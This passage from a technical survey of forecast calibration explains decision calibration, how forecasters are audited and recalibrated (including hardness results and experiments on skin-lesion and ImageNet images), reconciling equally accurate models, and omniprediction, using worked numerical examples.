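The image classifier could pass both checks and still mislead people who wanted to know whether a picture showed an animal, because those users don't belong to either of the table's first two classes.

The proof for full calibration relies on a user who reports a list of probabilities and whose loss is −log of the probability reported for the outcome that occurs. This loss is proper, so the user's best response is to repeat the forecast. Each forecast then leads to a different action, so being unbiased over the cases that share an action means being unbiased at each forecast separately. Real users usually have far fewer actions than there are possible forecasts, and the advantage of decision calibration over full calibration depends on that.

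### Named users and all users with K actions

It matters which users the promise covers. Suppose two groups of cases are equally common and have the same true frequencies, but the forecaster gives them different forecasts:

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| True frequencies | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |

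One user acts when the first outcome has a probability above 50%. This user acts in both groups, and the forecasts are exactly right on average across them. Another user can pay 0.75 for a bet that is worth 1 if the first outcome occurs. This user bets only in the second group, expecting to gain 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 per bet, but the average result is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, so never betting would have been better. The forecaster is decision-calibrated for the first user but not the second, even though both have two actions.

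If the forecaster knows who its users are and what their losses are, it can run one test for each action of each user. Fifty hospitals with four treatments each would need 200 tests. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of decision calibration, in which each user needs only the tests for its own actions. The guarantee doesn't cover other hospitals, or any of the fifty whose losses later change.

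Zhao and colleagues have a more ambitious goal of covering every user with K actions, including unknown users. If the errors must be exactly zero, however, this is no easier than full calibration, even for K = 2. To see why, suppose the forecaster uses finitely many forecasts, and consider a series of users who can buy the same bet at different prices. Choose the bet so that no two forecasts give it the same expected value, and set the prices so that each user buys under one more forecast than the user before. If neither of two neighboring users sees any bias, the forecast under which only one of them buys must be unbiased too. Repeating this for every forecast gives full calibration. Derr and colleagues prove a version of this result for yes-or-no outcomes, and another for more outcomes under mild geometric conditions.

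Allowing a small error makes decision calibration easier to achieve. Zhao and colleagues call a forecaster ε-decision-calibrated if the gap between real and simulated loss is at most ε times the largest Euclidean length of any of the user's loss lists ℓₐ. Requiring this for all users with K actions is equivalent to requiring that, for every best-response rule, the Euclidean lengths of the K lists of average errors add up to at most ε. Under this definition, many separate errors can cancel or be too rare to matter.

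The rigged forecaster from the previous section was about as badly calibrated as possible, but a user with two actions divides its 2⁵⁰ forecasts into only two groups. If a group is large, its errors almost certainly average out to nearly zero, and if it is small, it contributes little to the user's average loss. The rigged forecaster is therefore almost perfectly decision-calibrated for every two-action user. Someone who memorized which outcome followed each forecast could do far better, but the guarantee doesn't cover decision rules that rely on such memorization. With a tolerance of this kind, the number of cases needed to check a forecaster grows only polynomially with the numbers of outcomes and actions.

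The number of actions also matters when forecasts come in sequence. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) presents an efficient algorithm for three outcomes that keeps every user's total swap regret to about √(KT) over T rounds, where K is the user's number of actions. With four actions and a million rounds, that is 2,000, or 0.002 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Nearly eliminating the dependence on K would produce a forecaster whose total calibration error grows only as about T^(3/4), which nobody has achieved for four or more outcomes.

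### Where the promises stop

Everything so far concerns averages over cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that the company can give this guarantee to the hospital, which treats many patients, but the hospital can't give it to each patient. Even the hospital's own estimates may be wrong for large groups of patients. In the example with two groups, suppose that a user who acts gains 0.5 if the first outcome occurs and loses 0.5 otherwise. A user who acts in both groups expects an average gain of 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second, but the actual average is 0.2 in each. The user's estimate is right across the two groups together but off by 0.1 in each.

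Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, propose a check that would detect this. For each interval of expected payoffs, they measure the gap between expected and real payoffs and weight it by the interval's share of the cases. The error is the largest weighted gap. Here the worst interval contains just one of the groups, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Under their standard, users know when to expect a poor result, but they aren't guaranteed to choose the best action.

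Decision calibration also guarantees that following the forecast is best only among rules that use nothing but the forecast. A doctor who notices something about a patient that the forecast leaves out may do better by not following it. And the base-rate forecaster from the first section is decision-calibrated for every user.

Finally, the proofs assume that expected losses are linear in the forecast, meaning that they are weighted sums of the numbers in it. This holds for any loss table if there are finitely many outcomes and the forecast gives a probability for each. It fails for an investor who dislikes variance as such, and for many users who receive only a summary of the distribution. For example, suppose a shop orders a quantity a of a product, demand is y, and the loss is (y − a)². A forecast of average demand is enough to choose the order, but the expected loss also depends on how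 much demand varies. Forecasting the average of y² as well would solve the problem, because (y − a)² = y² − 2ay + a² is linear in y and y².

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that, for some practical classes of losses, this approach would add exponentially many quantities to the forecast, which would eliminate the efficiency gains that decision calibration was meant to bring.

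### Is low regret enough to trust a forecast?

Low swap regret is a weaker reason to trust a forecast than the "no regrets" property of full calibration. It only rules out improvements that replace an action with another every time the user takes it, which is why the user with the 45% threshold could have low swap regret and still miss a better rule.

Kiyani and colleagues accept this objection but argue that best responding is still the right policy for a cautious user. Their user knows which tests the forecaster passes but not the true frequencies behind each forecast,

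q(v) = E[y | f(x) = v].

Many q are consistent with the tests. For each rule, the user finds the largest average loss that any of these q would give, then picks the rule for which that loss is smallest.

If the forecaster has passed no tests, the forecasts could have any relation to the outcomes, so the cautious user ignores them and picks the action whose worst outcome is least harmful. If the forecaster is fully calibrated, only q(v) = v is possible, and the user best responds to the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the cautious user's best rule becomes the best response as soon as the list of tests includes one for each of the user's own K actions, and that further tests don't change this.

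The proof takes two steps:

- Under every q that passes the user's own tests, the best response has the same average loss, namely the one the user computed from the forecasts. An adversary who chooses q can't make it any worse.
- One of the possibilities is that every forecast is exactly right. In that case, no rival rule has a lower average loss than the best response. A rival's worst case is therefore at least as bad.

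In the image classifier example, acting on all three forecasts lowers the 45% user's average loss by 0.1125 compared with never acting, for every q that passes the user's tests. In reality, acting only on the 80% forecast would have lowered it by 0.1375. But the tests fix only the average over the three forecasts, so they also allow a world in which pictures with the 80% forecast never show an animal and pictures with the 50% forecasts show one 90% of the time. In that world, acting only on the 80% forecast would raise the average loss by 0.1125. A user who knows only that the forecaster passed the tests cannot tell which world is real.

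This is a good answer for someone who has only the forecasts and the promise. It is less convincing for a user who also has records of past outcomes and could learn from them that the 50% forecasts are too high. The theorem shows that best responding is the safest policy given what the user knows, but a better policy may still exist.

The result is also fairly stable. If each test holds only to within ε, best responding is at most KLε worse than the safest rule, where K is the number of actions and L is the length of the longest loss vector for any action. With three actions, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is at most 0.03 worse.

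When a forecaster is not decision-calibrated for a user, the cautious rule can differ from the best response. Suppose the user who can pay 0.75 for a bet knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all cases. Kiyani and colleagues show that this user should treat every forecast as if it were the overall average. The average probability of the first outcome is 0.7, so the user should never bet, which avoids the loss in the earlier example. If the forecasts are right on average within each of several ranges, the user should respond to the average forecast in the relevant range.

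Their experiment studies this kind of situation using small neural networks trained to forecast daily bike-rental demand and California house prices. A manager used the demand forecasts to choose one of three staffing levels, and an investor used the price forecasts to choose one of three investment levels. Training on squared error makes the forecast errors roughly uncorrelated with the forecasts, so the networks approximately pass the test with w(v) = v, but this doesn't make them decision-calibrated. The researchers compared best responding with the cautious rule for that single test, first on ordinary test data and then on outcomes altered to hurt one rule or the other while the forecasts still passed the test. The results are average payoffs, so higher is better.

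| Task | Outcomes | Best response | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes | Worst for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes | Worst for cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst for best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Housing | Worst for cautious rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

On ordinary data, caution reduced the payoff by about 2% for bikes and 4% for housing. Against the outcomes designed to hurt best responders, it raised the payoff by about 5% for bikes and 7% for housing. The experiment doesn't test the main theorem directly, because none of its forecasters was decision-calibrated. It does illustrate that best responding isn't always the safest policy when a forecaster has passed only a weaker test.

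## How a forecaster is made decision-calibrated, and at what cost

To make a forecaster decision-calibrated, researchers usually start with a trained one. They look for a user whom its forecasts would mislead, correct the forecasts for that user, and repeat. The correction is easy, but finding the user is harder because there are infinitely many possible loss tables with K actions.

### Straight boundaries

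With three outcomes, every forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one outcome. A user prefers action a to action b when v·ℓₐ < v·ℓ_b, which is the same as

v·(ℓₐ − ℓ_b) < 0.

The forecasts at which the two actions are equally good lie on a straight line, so a user with two actions divides the triangle into two regions. A user with K actions divides it into at most K regions with straight sides. With more outcomes, flat surfaces replace the lines.

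In machine learning, a rule of this kind is a linear classifier. It gives each category a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and picks the category with the highest score. Here the inputs are the forecast probabilities, the categories are the actions, and the weights are the losses with their signs reversed. Zhao and colleagues use this to turn auditing into a search over linear classifiers. The auditor looks for the one whose regions maximize

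V = Σₐ | E[(y − f(x)) · 1{f(x) is in region a}] |,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. As before, the forecaster is ε-decision-calibrated if this maximum is at most ε.

The auditor also needs few cases because the boundaries are straight. In any finite sample, some ways of dividing the cases will show errors purely by chance, and such errors become more likely as the number of possible divisions grows. A straight line can divide 100 points in a triangle into two groups in at most 4,951 ways, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ if any division is allowed. Zhao and colleagues prove that about K³k²/ε² cases are enough for K actions and k outcomes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With three actions, seven outcomes and ε = 0.1, this formula gives about 130,000 cases.

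### The recalibration algorithm

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Find the division into K regions with the largest V. If V is at most ε, stop.
2. For each region, compute the average error dₐ, which is the true outcome frequencies minus the average forecast.
3. Add dₐ to every forecast in region a. If this makes a probability negative, use the nearest valid forecast instead.
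4. Go back to the first step with the new forecasts.

Correcting errors for one user can create errors for another, because the shifted forecasts may cross that user's boundaries. The process must still end, because the squared error between forecasts and outcomes falls in every round.

To see by how much, let Pₐ be the share of cases in region a. Shifting a group of forecasts by their average error reduces their mean squared error by |dₐ|², so the overall reduction is Σ Pₐ|dₐ|². In the same notation, V is Σ Pₐ|dₐ|. The shares add up to 1, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average, so

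Σ Pₐ|dₐ|² ≥ (Σ Pₐ|dₐ|)² = V² > ε².

Moving an invalid forecast to the nearest valid one brings it closer to every possible outcome, so it can't undo the reduction in squared error. The squared error starts at 2 or less and can't go below 0, so there are at most 2/ε² rounds, or 200 when ε = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues use a looser inequality and get a bound of order K/ε².

By the same argument, the algorithm can't replace a good forecaster with the base rate, since that would raise the squared error. The new forecaster is at least as accurate as the old one, apart from a small sampling error. To forecast a new case, one applies the stored shifts in order to the original forecast.

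### One round by hand

The image classifier from the earlier examples issues four forecasts equally often. For users with two actions, the worst division separates the first forecast from the other three. A user who acts when "cat or dog" has a probability above 60% would divide them this way.

| Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | True frequencies | Shift | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
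| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | (−0.033, −0.033, 0.033, 0.033) | (0.367, 0.067, 0.433, 0.133) |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | (−0.033, −0.033, 0.033, 0.033) | (0.067, 0.367, 0.133, 0.433) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (−0.033, −0.033, 0.033, 0.033) | (0.067, 0.067, 0.433, 0.433) |

The first region holds a quarter of the cases and has an average error of length 0.2. The second holds three quarters and has an average error of length 0.067. Each contributes 0.05, so V is 0.1. The squared error falls by 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.0044 = 0.013, slightly more than the guaranteed 0.01.

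The last forecast was exactly right before the round and is now slightly wrong, because all the forecasts in a region move together. But the second and third forecasts now give "cat or dog" 43%, so the user with a threshold of 45% for "cat or dog" no longer acts on them, which lowers that user's average loss by 0.025. The user's own tests would never have led to this correction, because the user had no swap regret before the round.

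After this round, the largest V is 0.053, and the worst division separates one of the two middle forecasts from the rest. The next shift would lower the first forecast's probability for "boat" to −2%, so the algorithm would have to replace that forecast with the nearest valid one.

### Tests on images

One can try every division of four forecasts, but real data allow too many to try. Even with seven outcomes, two actions and 1,500 images, flat boundaries can divide the forecasts in about 16 quadrillion ways.

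Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the sharp boundaries with gradual ones, so that a forecast near a boundary belongs partly to each region. V then changes smoothly as the boundaries move, and gradient methods can increase it step by step, as in training a neural network. Because the regions overlap, the algorithm must compute the K shifts together by solving a small system of linear equations. A forecaster that passes every gradual test also passes the sharp ones, because a gradual boundary can be steep enough to be almost sharp. But a gradient search can get stuck before it finds the worst division.

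They tested this version in 2021 on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. Their neural network was about 90% accurate, and they set aside about 15% of the images for recalibration. In one test, a hospital chose whether to treat each lesion, and leaving a malignant one untreated carried a very high loss. Before recalibration, the hospital's real loss was usually much higher than the loss computed from the forecasts, but afterwards the two nearly matched.

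Next they drew 500 random loss tables with three actions and measured the gap between real and simulated loss for each. They compared their algorithm, decision recalibration, with two standard methods. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number to make all the forecasts more or less extreme. Dirichlet calibration fits a table of weights that lets each outcome's forecast probability depend on all the others. Decision recalibration, applied after temperature scaling, reduced both the average gap and the worst gap more than Dirichlet calibration did, and took only about five rounds. It also raised accuracy by 0.40 percentage points. The users' average real loss fell only slightly, so the main benefit was that users could better estimate their losses in advance.

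The second test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with between 10 and 1,000 categories. The researchers recalibrated existing networks on 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. The gaps shrank even with 1,000 categories, although the benefit was smaller, recalibration took more rounds and overfitting was more of a problem. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 categories, but with 1,000 its gap was too large to fit on the chart, probably because its table of weights then has a million entries, far more than 40,000 images can determine.

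These results are encouraging but fall short of the guarantee. With 1,000 outcomes, three actions and ε = 0.1, the formula K³k²/ε² gives 2.7 billion cases. Also, 500 random loss tables are unlikely to include the user whom the forecasts mislead most.

### Few cases, but a hard search

The search is hard for other algorithms as well as gradient methods. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum proved that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can audit decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, even for users with only two actions.

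The proof shows that an auditor could solve agnostic learning of halfspaces, a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. In this problem, each point in a set is labeled +1 or −1. Some flat boundary separates most of the +1 points from most of the −1 points, but not perfectly. The task is to find any rule that predicts the labels noticeably better than guessing.

Take a point v, written as a list of k probabilities, with label z. The proof turns it into a forecast and an outcome:

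- The forecast is v/3 plus an extra 1/3 for each of the first two outcomes.
- The true probabilities are the same, except that a label of +1 moves 1/3 from the second outcome to the first, and a label of −1 moves 1/3 from the first to the second.

The forecast for the first outcome is now too low wherever the label is +1 and too high wherever it is −1. If an auditor finds a region where that forecast is too low on average, most labels in that region are +1, so any fast auditor would also be a fast learner.

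Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that this learning problem is hard if a problem about XOR constraints is also hard. An XOR constraint requires an odd number, or an even number, of a few yes-or-no variables to be "yes". With many more random constraints than variables, no assignment of the variables satisfies much more than half of them. Daniely assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell such a random collection from one in which some assignment satisfies a fixed fraction well above half. If an assignment satisfied every constraint, Gaussian elimination would find it quickly, so the difficulty comes from the few constraints that are violated. Nobody has proved the assumption, and much of the support for it is that no one has found a fast algorithm.

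The hardness result is about the worst case, so a gradient search may work well on a real forecaster. But if the search finds no violation, the forecaster may still badly mislead a user whom the search missed.

### Tests that change gradually

The gradual tests that Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum use to cover every subset of outcomes belong to a weaker standard, called projected smooth calibration. Each outcome i gets its own weight

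wᵢ(v) = φᵢ(aᵢ·v),

where the entries of the list aᵢ lie between −1 and 1, and φᵢ is any function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than its input. The forecaster passes if |E[Σᵢ wᵢ(f(x))(yᵢ − f(x)ᵢ)]| is at most α for all such weights.

Gradual functions are easier to search because polynomials approximate them well. A polynomial of degree about 1/α comes within α of any allowed φ, whereas no polynomial closely approximates a sudden jump at every point. Such a polynomial expands into a weighted sum of products of up to about 1/α forecast probabilities. Finding the weighted sum that best matches the forecast errors is a linear problem, and a kernel method solves it without listing the products.

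The resulting algorithm takes time k^O(1/α). With an exponent of exactly 1/α and α = 0.1, it would take about 280 million steps for 7 outcomes and 10²⁰ for 100. If the auditor only needs to check groups of at most m outcomes, the number of cases grows roughly like m^O(1/α). Limiting φ to S-shaped curves of a fixed steepness reduces the exponent to about log(1/α), but then the forecast for "cat or dog" may no longer be close to a calibrated one. Under a similar XOR assumption, no algorithm for the full standard can run in time polynomial in both k and 1/α.

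Gradual tests can miss errors that matter to users with sharp thresholds. Suppose half the cases get a forecast of 49% and the event always happens, while the other half get 51% and it never happens. A user who acts only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every time. But a gradual test gives almost the same weight to both forecasts, so the errors nearly cancel, and the largest violation any such test can find is about 0.02.

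### Users who respond gradually

Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that the users themselves respond gradually. Under a smooth best response, a user who sees forecast v picks action a with probability proportional to

exp(−β v·ℓₐ).

The larger β is, the more often the user picks the best action. In the example above, a user who loses 1 for each mistake and has β = 10 acts 55% of the time when the forecast is 51%, and 45% of the time when it is 49%. This user is wrong in 55% of cases instead of all of them.

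*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* uses this idea for losses that are not linear in the outcome. For these losses, the forecaster must predict extra quantities, such as the average of y². The paper proves that if the forecaster predicts m quantities and users best respond in the ordinary way, an auditor needs at least about √m cases, even when users have only two actions.

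The proof resembles the birthday argument for full calibration. It biases the outcomes in ways that are hard to distinguish from random noise. In m dimensions, a flat boundary can split m suitably placed forecasts into any two groups. So whatever the pattern of biases, some user acts on exactly the forecasts that are biased in one direction.

By this bound, a million quantities would require only about 1,000 cases. But m can be infinite. For example, suppose each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount up to some level of consumption, and less beyond it. If that level differs from user to user, no finite list of quantities covers every user exactly, so by the same bound no finite number of cases would be enough.

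When users respond smoothly, the number of cases needed no longer depends on m and grows only polynomially with the number of actions and 1/ε. The paper's algorithm alternates between auditing and correcting, like the 2021 one, and the corrected forecaster's squared error is never higher than the original's. The number of cases the algorithm needs grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a version of the 2021 algorithm adapted to finite samples.

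By the forecaster's own estimates, responding smoothly raises the user's expected loss by at most (log K + 1)/β compared with the best response, which is 0.021 with three actions and β = 100. Economists often use smooth responses to model people who choose inconsistently, but a hospital whose protocol is to operate when the forecast is above 50% doesn't respond this way. It could randomize near the threshold, but then two patients with the same forecast might get different treatments. The computational problem also remains, because the running time is guaranteed to be polynomial only if some other procedure solves the auditing step.

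### Betting against the forecaster

The search is trivial if the users are known, because the forecaster can go through their tests one by one. Collina and colleagues present an algorithm that does this for yes-or-no outcomes, even when cases arrive in sequence and an adversary picks the outcomes.

The algorithm includes an imaginary opponent, whom they call a "hater", who bets that the forecaster will fail its tests. Each test is a weight function a(x, p), which may depend on the case x as well as the forecast p. In each round:

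1. The opponent spreads one unit of money over the tests, putting more on those that have paid off so far.
2. The forecaster adds up the weight functions in proportion to the bets, which gives a single function s(p).
3. The forecaster picks p, and the opponent wins s(p)(y − p) once the outcome y is known.

The forecaster can always keep the opponent's expected winnings close to zero without knowing y. If s(1) is positive or zero, it forecasts 1, and the opponent can't win because y − 1 is never positive. If s(0) is negative or zero, it forecasts 0. Otherwise s goes from positive to negative somewhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster randomizes between the two neighboring forecasts on either side of that change.

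Suppose the opponent bets half the money that forecasts are too low when the second doctor doesn't operate, and half that they are too high when the doctor does. Then s is 0.5 for forecasts up to 50% and −0.5 above that. The forecaster issues 50% or 51% with equal probability. If the patient is ill, the opponent's expected winnings are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.0025, and they are the same if the patient is well. A finer grid of forecasts would reduce these winnings.

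The opponent's betting method guarantees average winnings almost as high as if it had bet everything on the most successful test from the start. The shortfall after T rounds is about √(log(number of tests)/T). Since the opponent wins almost nothing, no test can have a violation much larger than this shortfall. The 50 hospitals from the previous section need 200 tests, or 400 if "too high" and "too low" count separately. Reducing every violation to 0.05 takes about 2,400 rounds, ignoring constants, and doubling the number of hospitals adds fewer than 300 rounds.

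The computing time grows linearly with the number of tests, not logarithmically. A list of 400 tests is manageable, but covering every possible user with K actions would require a list whose length grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, so this algorithm is still subject to the hardness result.

The algorithm can also improve an existing model. One way is to group the cases by the action the old model recommends to the user and run a separate copy of the algorithm on each group. Within each group, no single action, including the one the old model recommended, would then have done noticeably better than the new recommendations. Each additional old model multiplies the number of groups. To match only the old models' squared error, it is enough to add one test per model, with weight M(x) − f(x), where M is the old model and f is the new forecaster. The difference between the squared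 errors of M and f depends on the outcome only through (M(x) − f(x))y. If f passes the test, this difference is therefore the same as it would be if the forecasts were true, and no model could have a lower squared error than f if they were.

### Equally accurate models that recommend different actions

Two models can pass all of a hospital's tests and still lead to different decisions. Suppose that old men have a 90% risk of a disease, young women a 10% risk, and old women and young men 50% each, and that the four groups are equally common. A model that uses only age forecasts 70% for old patients and 30% for young ones. A model that uses only sex forecasts 70% for men and 30% for women. Both are fully calibrated and equally accurate, but a doctor who acts when the forecast risk is above 50% would make opposite decisions for half the patients, depending on which model they used.

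Reconcile, an earlier algorithm that Aaron Roth and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds cases where two models disagree and corrects whichever is further from the observed frequency. It works well in this example, where one model predicts 70% for old women, the other predicts 30%, and the observed frequency is 50%.

But agreement can also make decisions worse, as Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, demonstrate with two equally common kinds of patient. The first kind is never ill and the second always is. Here is their example with one choice of numbers:

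| | Never ill | Always ill | Squared error | Wrong decisions at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Second model | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 100% |
| Both after Reconcile | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 100% |

Half of all patients are ill. The first model's average forecast is 30% and the second's is 50%, so Reconcile raises the first model's forecasts by 20 percentage points. The two models now agree everywhere, and the first model's squared error has fallen. But a doctor who uses the first model was right about half the patients before the change and is now wrong about all of them.

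Du and colleagues' algorithm, ReDCal, alternates between reconciling the two models' forecasts and making them decision-calibrated for a finite list of loss functions. In the example, the second step would detect that the patients who get treated are never ill. In experiments that included ImageNet, ReDCal produced pairs of models with lower losses than earlier methods, and the forecasts of the two models in each pair led to the same recommended action in almost every case.

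## Omniprediction: matching the best rule for every loss at once

Decision calibration compares a user only with people who act on the same forecasts, so even a forecaster that always predicts the base rate passes. Omniprediction also compares the user with decision rules that use the information about each case directly, so an uninformative forecaster can fail.

### The three parts of an omnipredictor

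*Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a retailer that forecasts demand in its stores. In a simplified version, each store can stock one unit of an item, which sells for $1 if a customer wants it. The wholesale price c changes from day to day. If p is the probability of a sale, stocking the item is profitable on average when p > c. The retailer must train its forecaster before it knows the prices.

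An omnipredictor is defined relative to a loss class and a benchmark class, and it comes with a post-processing formula:

- The loss class contains every loss that a user might have. Here there is one for each wholesale price.
- The benchmark class contains decision rules that go straight from the information x to an action. One such rule is "stock the item if more than 500 people pass the store each day", and the class might include the same rule with every other cutoff.
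- The post-processing turns a forecast into an action for a given loss, without any further data. Here it is "stock the item if p > c".

Let a* be the best response under the loss ℓ. A forecaster f is an omnipredictor with error ε if

E[ℓ(a*(f(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

for every loss ℓ in the loss class and every rule h in the benchmark class. The best rule h can be different for each loss. At a wholesale price of $0.90, for example, a store needs more foot traffic to justify stocking the item than at $0.20. The same forecaster has to match all of these rules.

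The definition also works for more than two outcomes, as in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026). It works for forecasts made in sequence too, where *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) compares total losses over all rounds.

### Why true probabilities would work and a single classifier doesn't

A predictor that gave the true probability for every x would be an omnipredictor with no error, whatever the two classes were. For each x, the best response to the true probability has the lowest expected loss of any action, so no rule can do better on average. But the true probabilities are usually impossible to learn, so we need something to replace them.

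A classifier trained for one user can't. Take the example from the first section, where the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂) and both features lie between 0.1 and 1. The best linear rule for a user with a 50% threshold is to act when the score x₁ − x₂ is positive. Now consider two cases with the same score:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Score x₁ − x₂ | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 20% |
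| Second case | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 41% |

A user with a 30% threshold should act only in the second case. No formula applied to the score can separate the two cases, because both have the same score. Gopalan and colleagues, who introduced omniprediction in 2021, conclude that an omnipredictor must sometimes come from outside the benchmark class. In this example, no linear rule can match all the other linear rules, but the curved function x₁/(x₁ + x₂) can.

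### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

To build an omnipredictor, researchers test the forecast errors against weights that depend on x. A forecaster is multiaccurate for a collection of weight functions h if

E[h(x)(y − f(x))] = 0

for each of them. If h is 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, this means that the average forecast for men equals the true frequency among men. Multicalibration, which an earlier section described as calibration within groups, requires the same equation to hold separately among the cases that share each forecast.

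Suppose a forecaster gives half of men a 30% chance of being ill and the other half a 70% chance, and half of each group is ill. The forecaster is multiaccurate for men, because its average forecast for them matches the 50% who are ill, but it isn't multicalibrated.

The weights can be numbers other than 0 and 1, so benchmark rules can serve as weights if their actions are numbers, such as the quantity of a product to order. A calibrated forecaster is then multicalibrated if, among cases with the same forecast, no benchmark rule's action is correlated with the outcome.

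### The 2021 theorem

Gopalan and colleagues proved that any forecaster that is multicalibrated for the benchmark rules is an omnipredictor for a large class of convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss from the average of two actions is never greater than the average of their two losses. Squared error and absolute error are both convex.

For the proof, take all the cases with the same forecast p, and let h be any benchmark rule.

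1. Among these cases, replace the actions of h by their average over the cases where y = 1, and do the same for the cases where y = 0. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss. No real rule could act this way, since it would have to know the outcome, but the step gives a lower bound on the loss of h.
2. Multicalibration means that the actions of h are uncorrelated with the outcome here, so the two averages are equal. Therefore h does no better than a single constant action.
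3. The event happens with frequency p in these cases, so the best constant action is the best response to p. This is the action that the omnipredictor's user takes.

For example, suppose p is 50% and h chooses 0.2 in half of the cases and 0.8 in the other half, regardless of the outcome. Its average squared error is 0.34. Always choosing the average, 0.5, reduces this to 0.25.

In practice, multicalibration holds only approximately. If the covariance between h and the outcome is at most α on average over the forecasts, and changing the action by one unit changes the loss by at most B, then the omniprediction error is at most 2αB. The guarantee extends to weighted sums of benchmark rules because covariances add, and the error bound grows in proportion to the total size of the weights. This matters because common methods such as logistic regression build their rules from weighted sums of simpler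 ones.

Training does not require knowing the loss. It is enough to have an algorithm that finds a benchmark rule correlated with the outcome whenever a strong enough correlation exists. As with decision calibration, the learner can then correct the forecasts and search again.

### Where the 2021 theorem stops

Gopalan and colleagues also found a simple example that the theorem can't cover. Each case has three yes-or-no features, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The event happens exactly when an even number of the features are "yes".

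| Features that are "yes" | Share of cases | Does the event happen? | Guess of the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 3/8 | No | No |
| 2 | 3/8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1/8 | No | Yes |

Each feature is uncorrelated with the event, and so is every weighted sum of the three. A forecaster that always predicts 50% is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for these sums. But a user who relies on this forecaster to guess the outcome is wrong half the time, while the majority rule, which guesses "yes" if at least two features are "yes", is wrong only a quarter of the time.

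The majority rule applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so multicalibration for a set of rules doesn't guarantee that users do as well as thresholds of those rules. If a user's loss isn't convex, it doesn't even guarantee that they do as well as the rules themselves. Suppose a user's action is a number t, and the loss depends on t only through its sign. The weighted sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 is positive exactly when the majority rule guesses "yes", so for this user it does as well as the majority rule, and the 50% forecaster can't match it.

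This limit matters in practice because a choice such as whether to operate is a threshold decision. The remedy is to test the forecasts against the threshold rules too.

### A proof that works for any loss

A later proof shows which tests a given loss requires. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the simulated outcomes ŷ that also appear in the definition of decision calibration. Suppose that for every loss in the class:

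- the user's average loss from best responding is the same for real and simulated outcomes, to within e, and
- the average loss of each benchmark rule is the same for real and simulated outcomes, to within e.

Then f is an omnipredictor with error 2e. For any loss ℓ and any benchmark rule h,

E[ℓ(a*(f(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(a*(f(x)), ŷ)] + e
≤ E[ℓ(h(x), ŷ)] + e
≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + 2e.

The first line switches the user's loss from real outcomes to simulated ones, and the last line switches the loss of h back. The middle line needs no assumption about the real world, because in the simulation the forecasts are the true probabilities. This line holds even for a rule that uses details of x that don't affect the forecast.

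The argument doesn't use convexity, and it works for any number of outcomes. Many later algorithms rely on it, including the deterministic one that Noarov and Roth published in 2026.

### Which tests each loss needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, both conditions are tests of the kind in the first section. Let D(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) be how much greater the loss from action a is when the event happens than when it doesn't. As before, the gap between a rule's real and simulated loss is the average of D(a)(y − f(x)), where a is the action the rule picks.

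For the user's own best response, the weight D(a*(f(x))) depends only on the forecast, so full calibration would be enough, but Okoroafor and colleagues show that a weaker condition also suffices. As the forecast rises, D(a*(p)) can only fall or stay the same, because a user who thinks the event more likely picks actions better suited to it. For the first doctor, D falls from 0.9 to −0.1 at the 10% threshold. Any function that never rises can be built from single downward steps like this one. So if the errors nearly average out on each side of every threshold, the estimated losses are nearly right for all users who best respond.

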